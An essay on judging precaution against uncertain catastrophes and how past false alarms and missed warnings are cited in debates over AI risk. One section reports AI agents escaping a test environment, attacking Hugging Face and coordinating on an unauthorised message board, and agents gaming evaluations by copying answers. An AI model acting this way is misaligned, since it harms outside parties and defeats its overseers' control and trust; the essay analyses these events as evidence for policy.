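When the possible loss is vast, the rule can seem to justify anything. Suppose a disaster would kill 8 billion people, and a precaution would do as much harm as 8,000 deaths. Under the rule, the precaution is justified if the chance of disaster is more than one in a million. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented event is one in a million or one in a billion, so anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can demand almost any sacrifice to prevent it. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to return with an enormous reward.

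Ignoring every danger below a fixed probability can leave a government exposed to a substantial total risk. If there are 1,000 independent dangers and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the chance of at least one is nearly 10 percent, and a government that ignored each of them would have no defence against any. It is better to ask what the probability is based on. If it is based only on a story, someone can usually tell an equally speculative story in which the precaution itself leads to a catastrophe, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. This objection is much weaker against a person who puts a danger at 5 or 10 percent and explains how it would happen. That person may be wrong, but showing that requires examining the evidence.

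*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests that regulators should also examine whether the harm could spread quickly and exponentially, as in a pandemic, and how closely AI systems are connected to other systems that people depend on. Regulators could then investigate more than the size of an imagined loss, but nobody has yet turned these criteria into a working threshold.

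Some critics think there is no probability to put into the rule. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their book *AI Snake Oil*, call it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there is no past data to check the estimates against. Economists call this situation *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from ordinary risk. In a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein accepts that such uncertainty is real and that AI may involve it. People facing it are often tempted by the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the policy with the best worst case. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, recommends maximin for AI.

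Maximin, which chooses the policy with the least bad worst case, needs no probabilities but ignores every other outcome. Suppose one policy would lose 100 at worst and otherwise gain 50, while another would lose 99 at worst and otherwise gain nothing. Maximin favours the second because its worst loss is one unit smaller. The choice also depends on which worst cases someone has listed, and a drastic precaution may have a terrible worst case of its own.

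Sunstein takes a position between maximin and waiting for proof. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law and AI, he accepts a large margin of safety against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can determine, and asks only that regulators use the least costly means. Critics who cite him to oppose all precautionary regulation of AI therefore go further than he does.

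The cost-loss rule seldom requires an exact probability. If a precaution has a threshold of 1 percent, people whose estimates range from 2 to 30 percent should all support it, whoever is right. If the threshold were 10 percent, they would have to settle their disagreement, because some of their estimates would fall below it.

### Graded measures and better information

Because each measure has its own threshold, people can take cheap steps on weak evidence and prepare more expensive ones to use only if the evidence gets stronger, as American officials did with the swine flu vaccine in 2009.

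Measures that people can undo are also safer to take early, because a mistake does less lasting harm. Inaction can be irreversible too. A company that offers an AI model through its own online service can withdraw the model, but it cannot recall the model after publishing its weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training. The company should therefore want stronger evidence of safety before publishing the weights than before offering the service to a few users.

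Graded measures have limits. A mild step may do nothing against a serious danger, but officials may still count it as protection. Temporary rules can stay in force after they are no longer needed. With a fast-growing danger like COVID-19, by the time the evidence justifies a drastic step, it may be too late for a mild one to work.

People can also pay for better information before they decide. In the worked example, the precaution that costs 30 is too expensive to use on every alarm. But suppose the officials could investigate each alarm for 3 and learn for certain whether the danger was real. They would pay 180 for the investigations and 480 to prevent the 16 dangers they confirmed, and would lose 200 to the four they missed. The total of 860 is less than the 1,000 they would lose by doing nothing. If the precaution cost only 1, taking it at every alarm would be cheaper than investigating.

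The investigation also has to be accurate enough to change the decision. Suppose it confirms 12 of the 16 true alarms but also 11 of the 44 false ones. A confirmed alarm is then right 52 percent of the time, which is below the 60 percent that the drastic precaution requires. The officials should still do nothing, so they have wasted 180 on the investigation.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish *substantive* AI rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.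 They list 15 such measures, including a register of the most advanced models, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

Casper and colleagues doubt that the evidence needed to justify acting will appear on its own. In 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A safe record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and they think those successes made engineers more likely to ignore warnings.

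Casper and colleagues also recall that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. The dangers in both cases were real, so these examples cannot show how often a call for more evidence is only a delaying tactic. The case for process rules is stronger when it rests on how little burden they impose. A company that has to register a model unnecessarily loses little more than some time on paperwork. Independent risk assessments, also among the 15 measures, are more of a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments, but this reply applies less well to smaller companies.

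The researchers they criticise had asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The cost-loss rule supports that request if "highly committal" means drastic, but it does not support applying the same standard to an incident report.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific assessment that governments requested at a 2023 summit in Britain. Its 2026 edition had more than 100 contributors, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage.

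Policy advisers face the problem of false alarms and missed warnings with the added question of when to act. The simple rule is for a single choice between acting and not acting, but a government can reconsider every month. Waiting is sensible if the evidence will improve before the harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why it may not. Tests before release are a poor guide to how a model will behave in use, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Major laws take years to pass, while the best systems improve from month to month. Many people may therefore be using the next generation of models by the time researchers understand the current one.

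The dilemma is more severe for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find solid evidence of harm from AI-generated media, for example, so a government can act on that evidence without having to guess. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence comes mostly from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

Supporters and opponents of regulation could both quote the dilemma, because it describes two errors, acting too early and acting too late, without indicating how much harm either would do. This is partly deliberate, since the assessment makes no policy recommendations and leaves value judgements to governments. But whether it is too early to act depends on the specific measure. In February 2020, it was too early to close Britain's schools, given what officials knew, but late to start expanding the country's capacity to test for the virus.

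Bengio and colleagues describe some ways to make the choice less stark. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer states in advance which safeguards it will add if a model reaches a particular level of capability. The developer therefore sets the threshold for acting before hindsight or a planned release date can bias its judgement. But the commitment fails if the tests miss the capability, and outsiders have no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points agreed by AI researchers from around the world, asks policymakers to get more evidence from developers through reporting requirements.

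In 2025, several AI developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If it turns out that no novice could have succeeded even with a model's help, the concern will have been a false alarm. Even so, adding the safeguards will not have been an overreaction if they imposed a small burden compared with the harm the developers had reason to fear.

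## How past alarms are used in the debate over AI risk

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on X that people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that such fears, which people had voiced for years, were now reaching the mainstream.

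Commentators soon compared Coxon with people who had predicted earlier disasters. Their comparisons, and those made by people who share his fears, help test the claim that people draw lessons mainly from overreactions. Nobody seems to have counted which past events people cite in debates about AI. A collection of essays can show what kinds of argument people make, but not how common each kind is.

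### Predictions of ruin

That week the Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) compared Coxon's words with older predictions. In 1970 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next decade. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter warned that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s. In 2018 the activist Greta Thunberg repeated a warning that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. The editors wrote that Coxon would worry them if they had not heard countless predictions like these.

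Only Ehrlich's prediction clearly failed. Carter was describing what would happen if demand kept growing by 5 percent a year, and he was talking about proven reserves, which are only the oil that companies have already found and can profitably extract. Thunberg's five years were the deadline for giving up fossil fuels, not for extinction. Few climate scientists expect extinction, but the passing of the deadline does not prove the warning false.

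The political scientist John Mueller, who has long argued that Americans exaggerate the threats they face, made a stronger case a week later in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), which quotes six predictions from the past century. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, the novelist H. G. Wells thought that the end of all life was close, the diplomat Joseph Grew thought that war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world, and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected even worse wars. In 1979 the leading international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that he did not believe anything could prevent a nuclear war. A 1982 bestseller claimed that people would soon have to choose between destroying themselves and getting rid of nuclear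 weapons.

These people were eminent and well informed, and several could explain how the disaster would happen. They also predicted vast wars or the end of civilisation, so they resemble Coxon more closely than people who were afraid of coffee do. Their record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain that AI will destroy humanity.

It is much weaker evidence against an estimate of 10 percent. If six independent disasters each had a 10 percent chance of happening, there would still be a 53 percent chance that none of them would happen. Mueller also chose predictions that failed, and some of the predicted disasters may have been averted. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If Kennedy was roughly right, Morgenthau was far too confident, but the danger he feared was real. Mueller quotes with approval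 a *New York Times* editorial which argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, but warnings may contribute to that decision.

Mueller makes a stronger point when he complains that people who warn about AI have made themselves hard to refute. Morgenthau lost credibility as years passed without a nuclear war. But if humanity still exists in ten years, people who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction can say that they were "90 percent right".

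Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent a decade and another puts it at 1 percent. A decade without extinction favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1, and it would take about 24 such decades to favour it by 10 to 1. Surviving a few decades therefore does little to refute the higher estimate or confirm the lower one. To judge which forecaster to trust, we have to look at what each predicts about nearer events.

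Some of those predictions are bold enough that they could be proven wrong. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the blogger Scott Alexander helped write, AI exterminates humanity in mid-2030. The psychologist Steven Pinker made fun of it in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026), noting that its forecasters had called 2027 the most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. That was their date for the arrival of superhuman AI, not for extinction, and people will be able to check it well before 2030.

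A missed warning can also end up on a list of false alarms. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis, a technology specialist at the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. He includes a 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions, which he counts as a failure because he puts the toll of COVID-19 at 7 million over three years. But 7 million is only the number of deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated that nearly 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021 alone. Whatever the exact toll, a government that had prepared for the predicted pandemic would have benefited within a year.

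Lewis makes one exception to his rule. He thinks nuclear war did threaten humanity's existence, although it never happened either. He must therefore be judging that danger by what the weapons could do rather than by whether past predictions came true. People who fear AI want him to judge AI the same way.

### Two memories of COVID-19

Seven months before Coxon resigned, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, compared AI to COVID-19, a danger that people noticed too late. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asked readers to think back to February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. He thought AI was in the same phase of seeming overblown and would be much bigger than COVID-19. His evidence came from his own job, where he could describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find that AI had written and tested it. He expected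 lawyers, accountants and other office workers to have the same experience within a few years.

Shumer warned about work, not extinction, and most of his advice was inexpensive to follow. He told readers to pay $20 a month for a good AI model, practise with it for an hour a day, save money and be careful about new debt. By the cost-loss rule, a person could follow this advice without thinking mass job losses were likely.

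Shumer's comparison with the pandemic adds little to his case. In February 2020 the virus was already killing people, and scientists were estimating how deadly it was. Shumer relied on his own experience and that of a few lawyers he knew. Many things that seem overblown turn out to be overblown, so the feeling he describes doesn't show whether AI is one of them.

Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who both work on AI policy, recalled the pandemic differently in their reply to Shumer, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). They thought Shumer was asking for the kind of panicked, protective behaviour that people had misjudged even during a real pandemic. They feared that such talk would push legislators to restrict AI and make people miss its benefits. One benefit they cited was that a father had used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and get him life-saving care.

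Their charge does not fit what Shumer recommended, which was mostly to use AI more, such as by buying a $20 subscription. But they have a point about his opening, because a reader who has just been reminded of a disease that killed millions may support far more drastic measures than he proposed.

Memories of COVID-19 as a missed warning and as an overreaction can both be accurate, because they concern different months. Governments did too little in February 2020, and some of what they did later may have been excessive. If the British inquiry is right that earlier, milder steps might have prevented the country's first lockdown, anyone who considers that lockdown an overreaction should partly blame the missed warning.

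Other writers treat the pandemic mainly as a lesson about governments. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, warns against rushed regulation and thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI. The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* argues that states acting to prevent a catastrophe can pass off their failures as necessities, and that COVID-19 gives little reason to trust them to correct themselves. A columnist in The Spectator Australia says the expert class mismanaged the dangers of the 2007–08 financial crisis, radical Islam and COVID-19.

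A person can therefore know a lot about missed warnings and still not want to heed more warnings. The columnist concludes that the experts who handled the earlier dangers so badly should not be the only people trusted with the next one. That is a reasonable worry about who should respond to AI, but it is not a reason to think the danger is smaller.

### Prophets who were partly right

In October 2025 a blogger revisited the sceptics' favourite examples and argued that the prophets had been right. Machines did put textile workers out of work, people did plan revolutions in coffee houses, and books did make educated people worse at reciting long poems from memory. The blogger accepted that the benefits had been greater than the harms and that the prophets got many details wrong. For example, people had predicted that coffee houses would destroy society, when a more careful forecast would have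 been that they would produce rebels.

One reader objected that the essay cherry-picked its examples too. Prophets of doom had also predicted that the Rapture would come the month before, and that legalising gay marriage would lead to legal bestiality. The reader wrote that it would take unbiased data to show that people do not exaggerate new dangers. Another reader defended the essay, saying it only set out to correct the impression that such prophets are always wrong. A few examples are enough to correct that impression, but not to show that old warnings were generally more accurate than people think.

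A third reader noticed that nearly all of the essay's examples were of gradual social change, which looks like ruin mainly to people who valued the old ways. Predictions that everyone will die are a different kind of claim, and the essay includes none that came true. Its examples are more relevant to warnings like Shumer's. He could be right that AI will take many people's jobs but wrong about how bad the result will be, much as the weavers were right about the power loom.

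Will Petillo came closer to counting past alarms in a contribution to *Memetic Judo #1*, an online essay on how to answer people who dismiss AI risk as one more failed prophecy. Petillo excluded religious predictions and considered only disasters that many leading experts had warned about. Four came to mind: mass starvation from overpopulation, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. Petillo judged the first false and the other three to be real dangers that people had averted or were averting. Petillo therefore concluded that people should assume by default that the risk from AI is real.

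Four cases are too few to support such a strong conclusion. Petillo admits to working entirely from memory, and people are more likely to remember warnings that experts still take seriously. The list omits Mueller's prime minister, for instance, although many people shared his fears. Also, most scientists who warned about the ozone layer or the climate were not predicting extinction. Still, warnings that experts support are worth examining separately, because Mazur found that warnings from ordinary scientific research had the better record.

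### Races that only one side was running

Some people who fear AI study past overreactions closely. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), written for researchers who worry about AI, describes two arms races in which the other side was barely competing.

The first began with the physicist Leo Szilard, whose idea of a nuclear chain reaction is central to Stuart Russell's story about experts who underrate a danger. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project followed, and cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year. But Germany's leaders had decided against a comparable programme in June 1942. They thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also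 could not guarantee that a chain reaction would not ignite the atmosphere.

In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles within a few years. Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst at RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem in his first summer there. He did not join the generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect from it. In 1961, a new estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about forty.

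Belfield thinks these mistakes may have brought about nuclear weapons roughly a decade early and long-range missiles about five years early. Similarly, people who fear AI might support a crash programme to build it because they believe a more reckless rival is ahead. Belfield urges them to find out whether the rival is racing, to be careful when officials stress secrecy, and not to give up their influence as experts too easily. None of this implies that AI is safe. If Belfield is right, speeding up AI by mistake would be worse the more dangerous AI is.

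The two stories are weak evidence that rivals usually turn out not to be racing. Belfield names similar mistakes about Soviet bombers in the 1950s and American biological weapons in the 1970s, but also an underestimate. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949. In the discussion after the essay, Belfield called it an open question whether overestimates are more common, and said the stories were meant to remind people of one possible outcome.

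Belfield also considers the decisions of 1939 to 1942 defensible, given what people knew. On that view, the Manhattan Project began as a reasonable response to what proved to be a false alarm. One reader thought the tragedy was that the project continued after the German programme had stopped. Allied investigators found good evidence in late 1944 that it had stopped, some eight months before the first atomic test, but by then the project had become hard to halt. Anyone who supports an emergency programme for AI should therefore decide in advance what discovery would end it.

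The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fear of AI much better known with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the Brownstone Institute, he has also warned that rules and institutions created in a panic may be hard to undo.

### The same history in both columns

People who fear AI cite missed warnings and averted disasters as well as overreactions, so it is not true that people concerned with AI learn only from overreactions. The claim fits the sceptics better, though even they know about missed warnings. Lewis mentions both September 11 and the 2008 financial crisis, but as events that made Americans lose faith in their ability to manage change and so become readier to believe in catastrophes.

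The two sides often cite the same events and classify them differently.

| Past danger | Cited as a false alarm or an overreaction | Cited as a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Mueller: eminent people predicted it and it never came | *Memetic Judo #1*: people averted it |
| COVID-19 | Chilson and Frazier: people panicked | Shumer: people noticed too late |
| Machines and work | CSIS: automation created more jobs than it destroyed | The 2025 blogger: textile workers did lose their jobs |

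Y2K is another such case. *Harvard psychologist*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Pinker compared some modern threats to Y2K, which he treated as a worry about nothing. But someone who thinks the programmers' repairs mattered could use Y2K to argue for more work on AI safety.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) replies to Pinker that many mistaken predictions in the past cannot justify dismissing every new one. That is right, but people still need a starting point, and they usually use a base rate. Choosing a base rate for AI is difficult because AI belongs to many groups at once.

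*Red teaming existential risk from AI* starts from the fact that humans have never gone extinct. Its base rate is therefore zero, and it recommends that any estimate of the danger from technology start there. But if someone starts from a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can ever raise it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested a less extreme rule. If something has happened s times in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is

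(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule gives very different answers for different comparisons.

| Comparison | Record | What the rule estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of human history | No extinction in about 20,000 decades | Extinction in the next decade | 0.005% |
| The nuclear age | No extinction in 8 decades | Extinction in the next decade | 10% |
| Mueller's six predictions | None came true | The next such prediction is right | 12.5% |
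| Mazur's controversies about technology | 18 of 31 warnings were valid | The next such warning is valid | 58% |

None of these figures is a good estimate of the danger from AI. With few cases, the result comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption that every rate is equally likely, which is why Mueller's list of failures gives a figure slightly above the 10 percent he mocks. He also chose his cases because they had failed. Mazur's controversies were about limited hazards such as mercury in fish. But the results range from 1 in 20,000 to more than half, so the estimate depends largely on which past cases are used for comparison.

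A better approach is to look for features that distinguish real dangers from false alarms. One candidate is the extent of expert concern. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Most were academics with no link to an AI company.

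Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, suspects people in the industry of telling scare stories to attract attention and investment. The survey is a good answer to that suspicion. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the more careful point that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best. Building AI systems indeed doesn't teach people how societies deal with dangerous technologies, and a probability given in a survey is not a research finding. Even so, this much concern among researchers makes the alarm over AI more like the one over the ozone layer than like most moral panics.

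It seems harder to show how AI would cause harm than it was for ozone depletion or nuclear weapons. Chemists could test in a laboratory how chlorine destroys ozone, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what nuclear weapons do. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) complains that Shumer describes no harm beyond lost jobs. That criticism is fair to Shumer's essay but not to *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases biological weapons in major cities and hunts down the survivors with drones. Each added detail makes such a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told. Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) calls most of these scenarios preposterous.

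Lawfare makes a more useful criticism in its review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. The review says their case depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. People can at least study the first question and see how the third turns out.

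Sceptics have also made failed predictions about the speed of AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, points out that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would stop making simple arithmetic mistakes, and doubted in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially. *Will AI Destroy the World?*, a sceptical essay, inadvertently supports Alexander's point. It concludes that people overestimate the harm new technologies do, but its examples include experts who underestimated a technology by predicting that the internet and the iPhone would come to little. Rapid progress makes AI more like COVID-19 in one respect, because a late response would be more harmful. But the iPhone also spread quickly, so speed alone is not a sign of danger.

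The most important disagreement is over whether people will get a chance to correct their mistakes. Lind thinks of AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence, so he expects its problems to be separate too. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who points out that officials can already charge companies that release dangerous or defective products. This works when the harm is limited and someone survives to bring the case.

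Connor Leahy, who fears AI, bases his argument on the "blast radius" of technologies. An explosion in a TNT factory can destroy a city block and a nuclear arsenal can destroy many cities, so he expects some later technology to be able to destroy everything, perhaps by accident. *Memetic Judo #1* repeats this argument, even though the essay elsewhere calls it unreliable to extend past trends into the future. One of its readers drew the opposite lesson from the history of machines. Most new machines break down, the reader argued, so a rogue AI might too, for instance if a memory fault stopped every copy at once. The reader thought a catastrophe was still possible, but could not see how anyone could be 90 percent sure of one.

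## How warnings about AI have turned out so far, and what was done

Some warnings about AI are now old enough to check. To score one fairly, we need to know what the person predicted, by what date and on what condition, and whether that date has passed. The condition matters because someone who predicts a disaster unless governments act is not wrong if governments act and no disaster follows. A call for precaution should be judged separately because it isn't a prediction. By the cost-loss rule, a person can sensibly ask a company to test its models for dangerous abilities while expecting most of the models to pass.

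Critics often mix warnings that have failed with warnings that are not yet due. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, accused technology executives of raising false alarms about AI for years to make their products look powerful, and wrote that none of the dangers had come to pass. One of the alarms was a 2023 statement by executives and researchers that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They gave no date. Another was Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years, a period that ends in 2036. Jones also mentions predictions of mass job losses. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years, which means by 2030 at the latest.

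Other entries on Jones's list are failed promises, such as Bill Gates's 2004 claim that spam would disappear within two years. These are a reason to distrust technology executives' optimism as well as their fears. Jones also lists losing control of AI among the things that have not happened, but less than three months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company.

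### A small sample of forecasts

The sample below includes errors in both directions on purpose, so it can't show which kind is more common.

| Forecast or warning | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016: AI will be better than radiologists | 2021 | Too early |
| 2019: people could misuse GPT-2 to write fake news and spam | No date | Little sign of misuse |
| 2021: AI will score about 13% on a hard mathematics test | June 2022 | It scored 50% |
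| 2022: AI has a 2% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | It got one |
| 2023: fake recordings and images will flood the 2024 elections | 2024 | Some fakes, no flood |
| Months before July 2026: OpenAI is not monitoring its models properly during tests | No date | Agents broke out of a test |
| 2026: AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity | 2036 | Not due |

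OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version at first, because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. OpenAI described the delay as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right, though journalists wrote headlines calling the model too dangerous to release. It published larger versions in stages and the full model that November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

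The GPT-2 case is easier to judge than Y2K, because anyone could use the full model afterwards and no wave of fake news followed. Delaying the release was probably unnecessary for GPT-2. The delay also did little harm, since researchers waited nine months for a model that two graduate students copied in the meantime. People have since used much better models for spam and propaganda, so OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse but early in worrying about it.

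The fears about the 2024 elections were more specific. Many people feared that deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images, would change the result of an election. In late 2023 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press that he expected a tsunami of misinformation, though he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong. Afterwards Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are sceptical of many claims about AI, reviewed 78 uses of AI in that year's elections that the magazine WIRED had collected. They found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the main elections.

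Neither count measures votes, and both miss whatever people sent each other privately. Precautions may also have helped. Meta said that its image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the candidates and President Biden in the month before the American election. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary, and within weeks federal regulators ruled such calls illegal without the recipient's consent. These measures alone probably did not prevent a flood of deepfakes, because free tools for making them were easy to find. Deepfakes did circulate, as predicted, but the prediction that they would decide major elections looks like a false alarm.

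### Forecasts that AI overtook

Sceptics have also been wrong. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. They expected a score of nearly 13 percent by June 2022, but the best model reached just over 50 percent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a 9 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *Superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it a 2 percent chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

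These forecasts are better evidence than a collection of embarrassing quotations, because the organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers. But both concern mathematics, so one unexpected surge could explain both misses. They also concern what AI can do, not what harm it will cause. The same superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 percent, while the specialists put it at 3 percent. The superforecasters' surprise over the Olympiad is a reason to give their figure somewhat less weight. It does not show that the specialists' figure is right, because the specialists were surprised too, and the organisers later found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about extinction.

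Some people who fear AI have overestimated it. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years later hospitals were still short of radiologists, and Hinton admitted that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. In 2023 he predicted that AI would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years. That forecast cannot be proved wrong until 2043, but his record on radiology is a reason for caution about the early end of the range.

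### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of whether its models could exploit software flaws, agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the immediate harm was limited but that observers considered it the first real case of a loss of control that researchers had long feared.

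About a month before the first security alert, one OpenAI team noticed that an agent was using the message board and that some agents had reached the internet without permission, according to Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. Months before the attack, two employees had also told executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, according to messages seen by The New York Times and described in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

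This was a missed warning, and it was more specific than most of those before Pearl Harbor or September 11 because it concerned the right models and the right weakness. Heeding it would have meant interrupting a test. OpenAI later conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

Hindsight may still make the staff on call look more careless than they were. Judging them fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they received that summer and how many led to nothing. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some employees had raised concerns about security even before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022. After years of such complaints, executives may easily have seen another as routine. But the two employees attributed the refusal to the release date, which is a simpler explanation.

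The attack confirms the fairly narrow warning that capable agents may break rules to finish a task. OpenAI says its agents were trying to complete the evaluation, and its investigators found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent exploited a flaw to reach a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received credit for success. None of this suggests that the agents wanted to harm anyone. But the attack weakens Marc Andreessen's argument that AI is safe because it has no goals of its own, since agents can do damage while pursuing a goal that people gave them.

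The incident also gives some support to Yann LeCun's view that engineers can make AI safe by trial and correction, because people noticed the failure, survived it and could study it. Whether they would get the same chance with a more capable system is still in dispute.

### A search for failed prophecies

In early 2025 a writer who worries about AI tried to find the predictions of catastrophe that sceptics say have failed. At a conference the month before, the journalist Kevin Roose had said that people were starting to discount warnings about AI because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". The writer first looked at five published accusations of crying wolf, including one Roose had made on a podcast. None of them cited a failed prediction, and some treated a call for regulation as a forecast of disaster.

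The writer then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of catastrophe from AI that had since proved false. No reply met that standard. In the closest one, someone claimed that the protest group StopAI had once said every model above a certain size risked causing sudden extinction, and had later removed the statement from its website. The writer could not confirm this but found it plausible.

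Another reply pointed to The Future Society, a non-profit that in 2023 had proposed audits and other strict rules for models trained with at least 10²³ calculations. It said such models could threaten humanity's existence if their goals were seriously wrong. Meta had already published a model above that threshold. The reply's writer considered the threshold a mistake that made safety advocates look alarmist, but not a false prediction, because the organisation had only said what such models might do.

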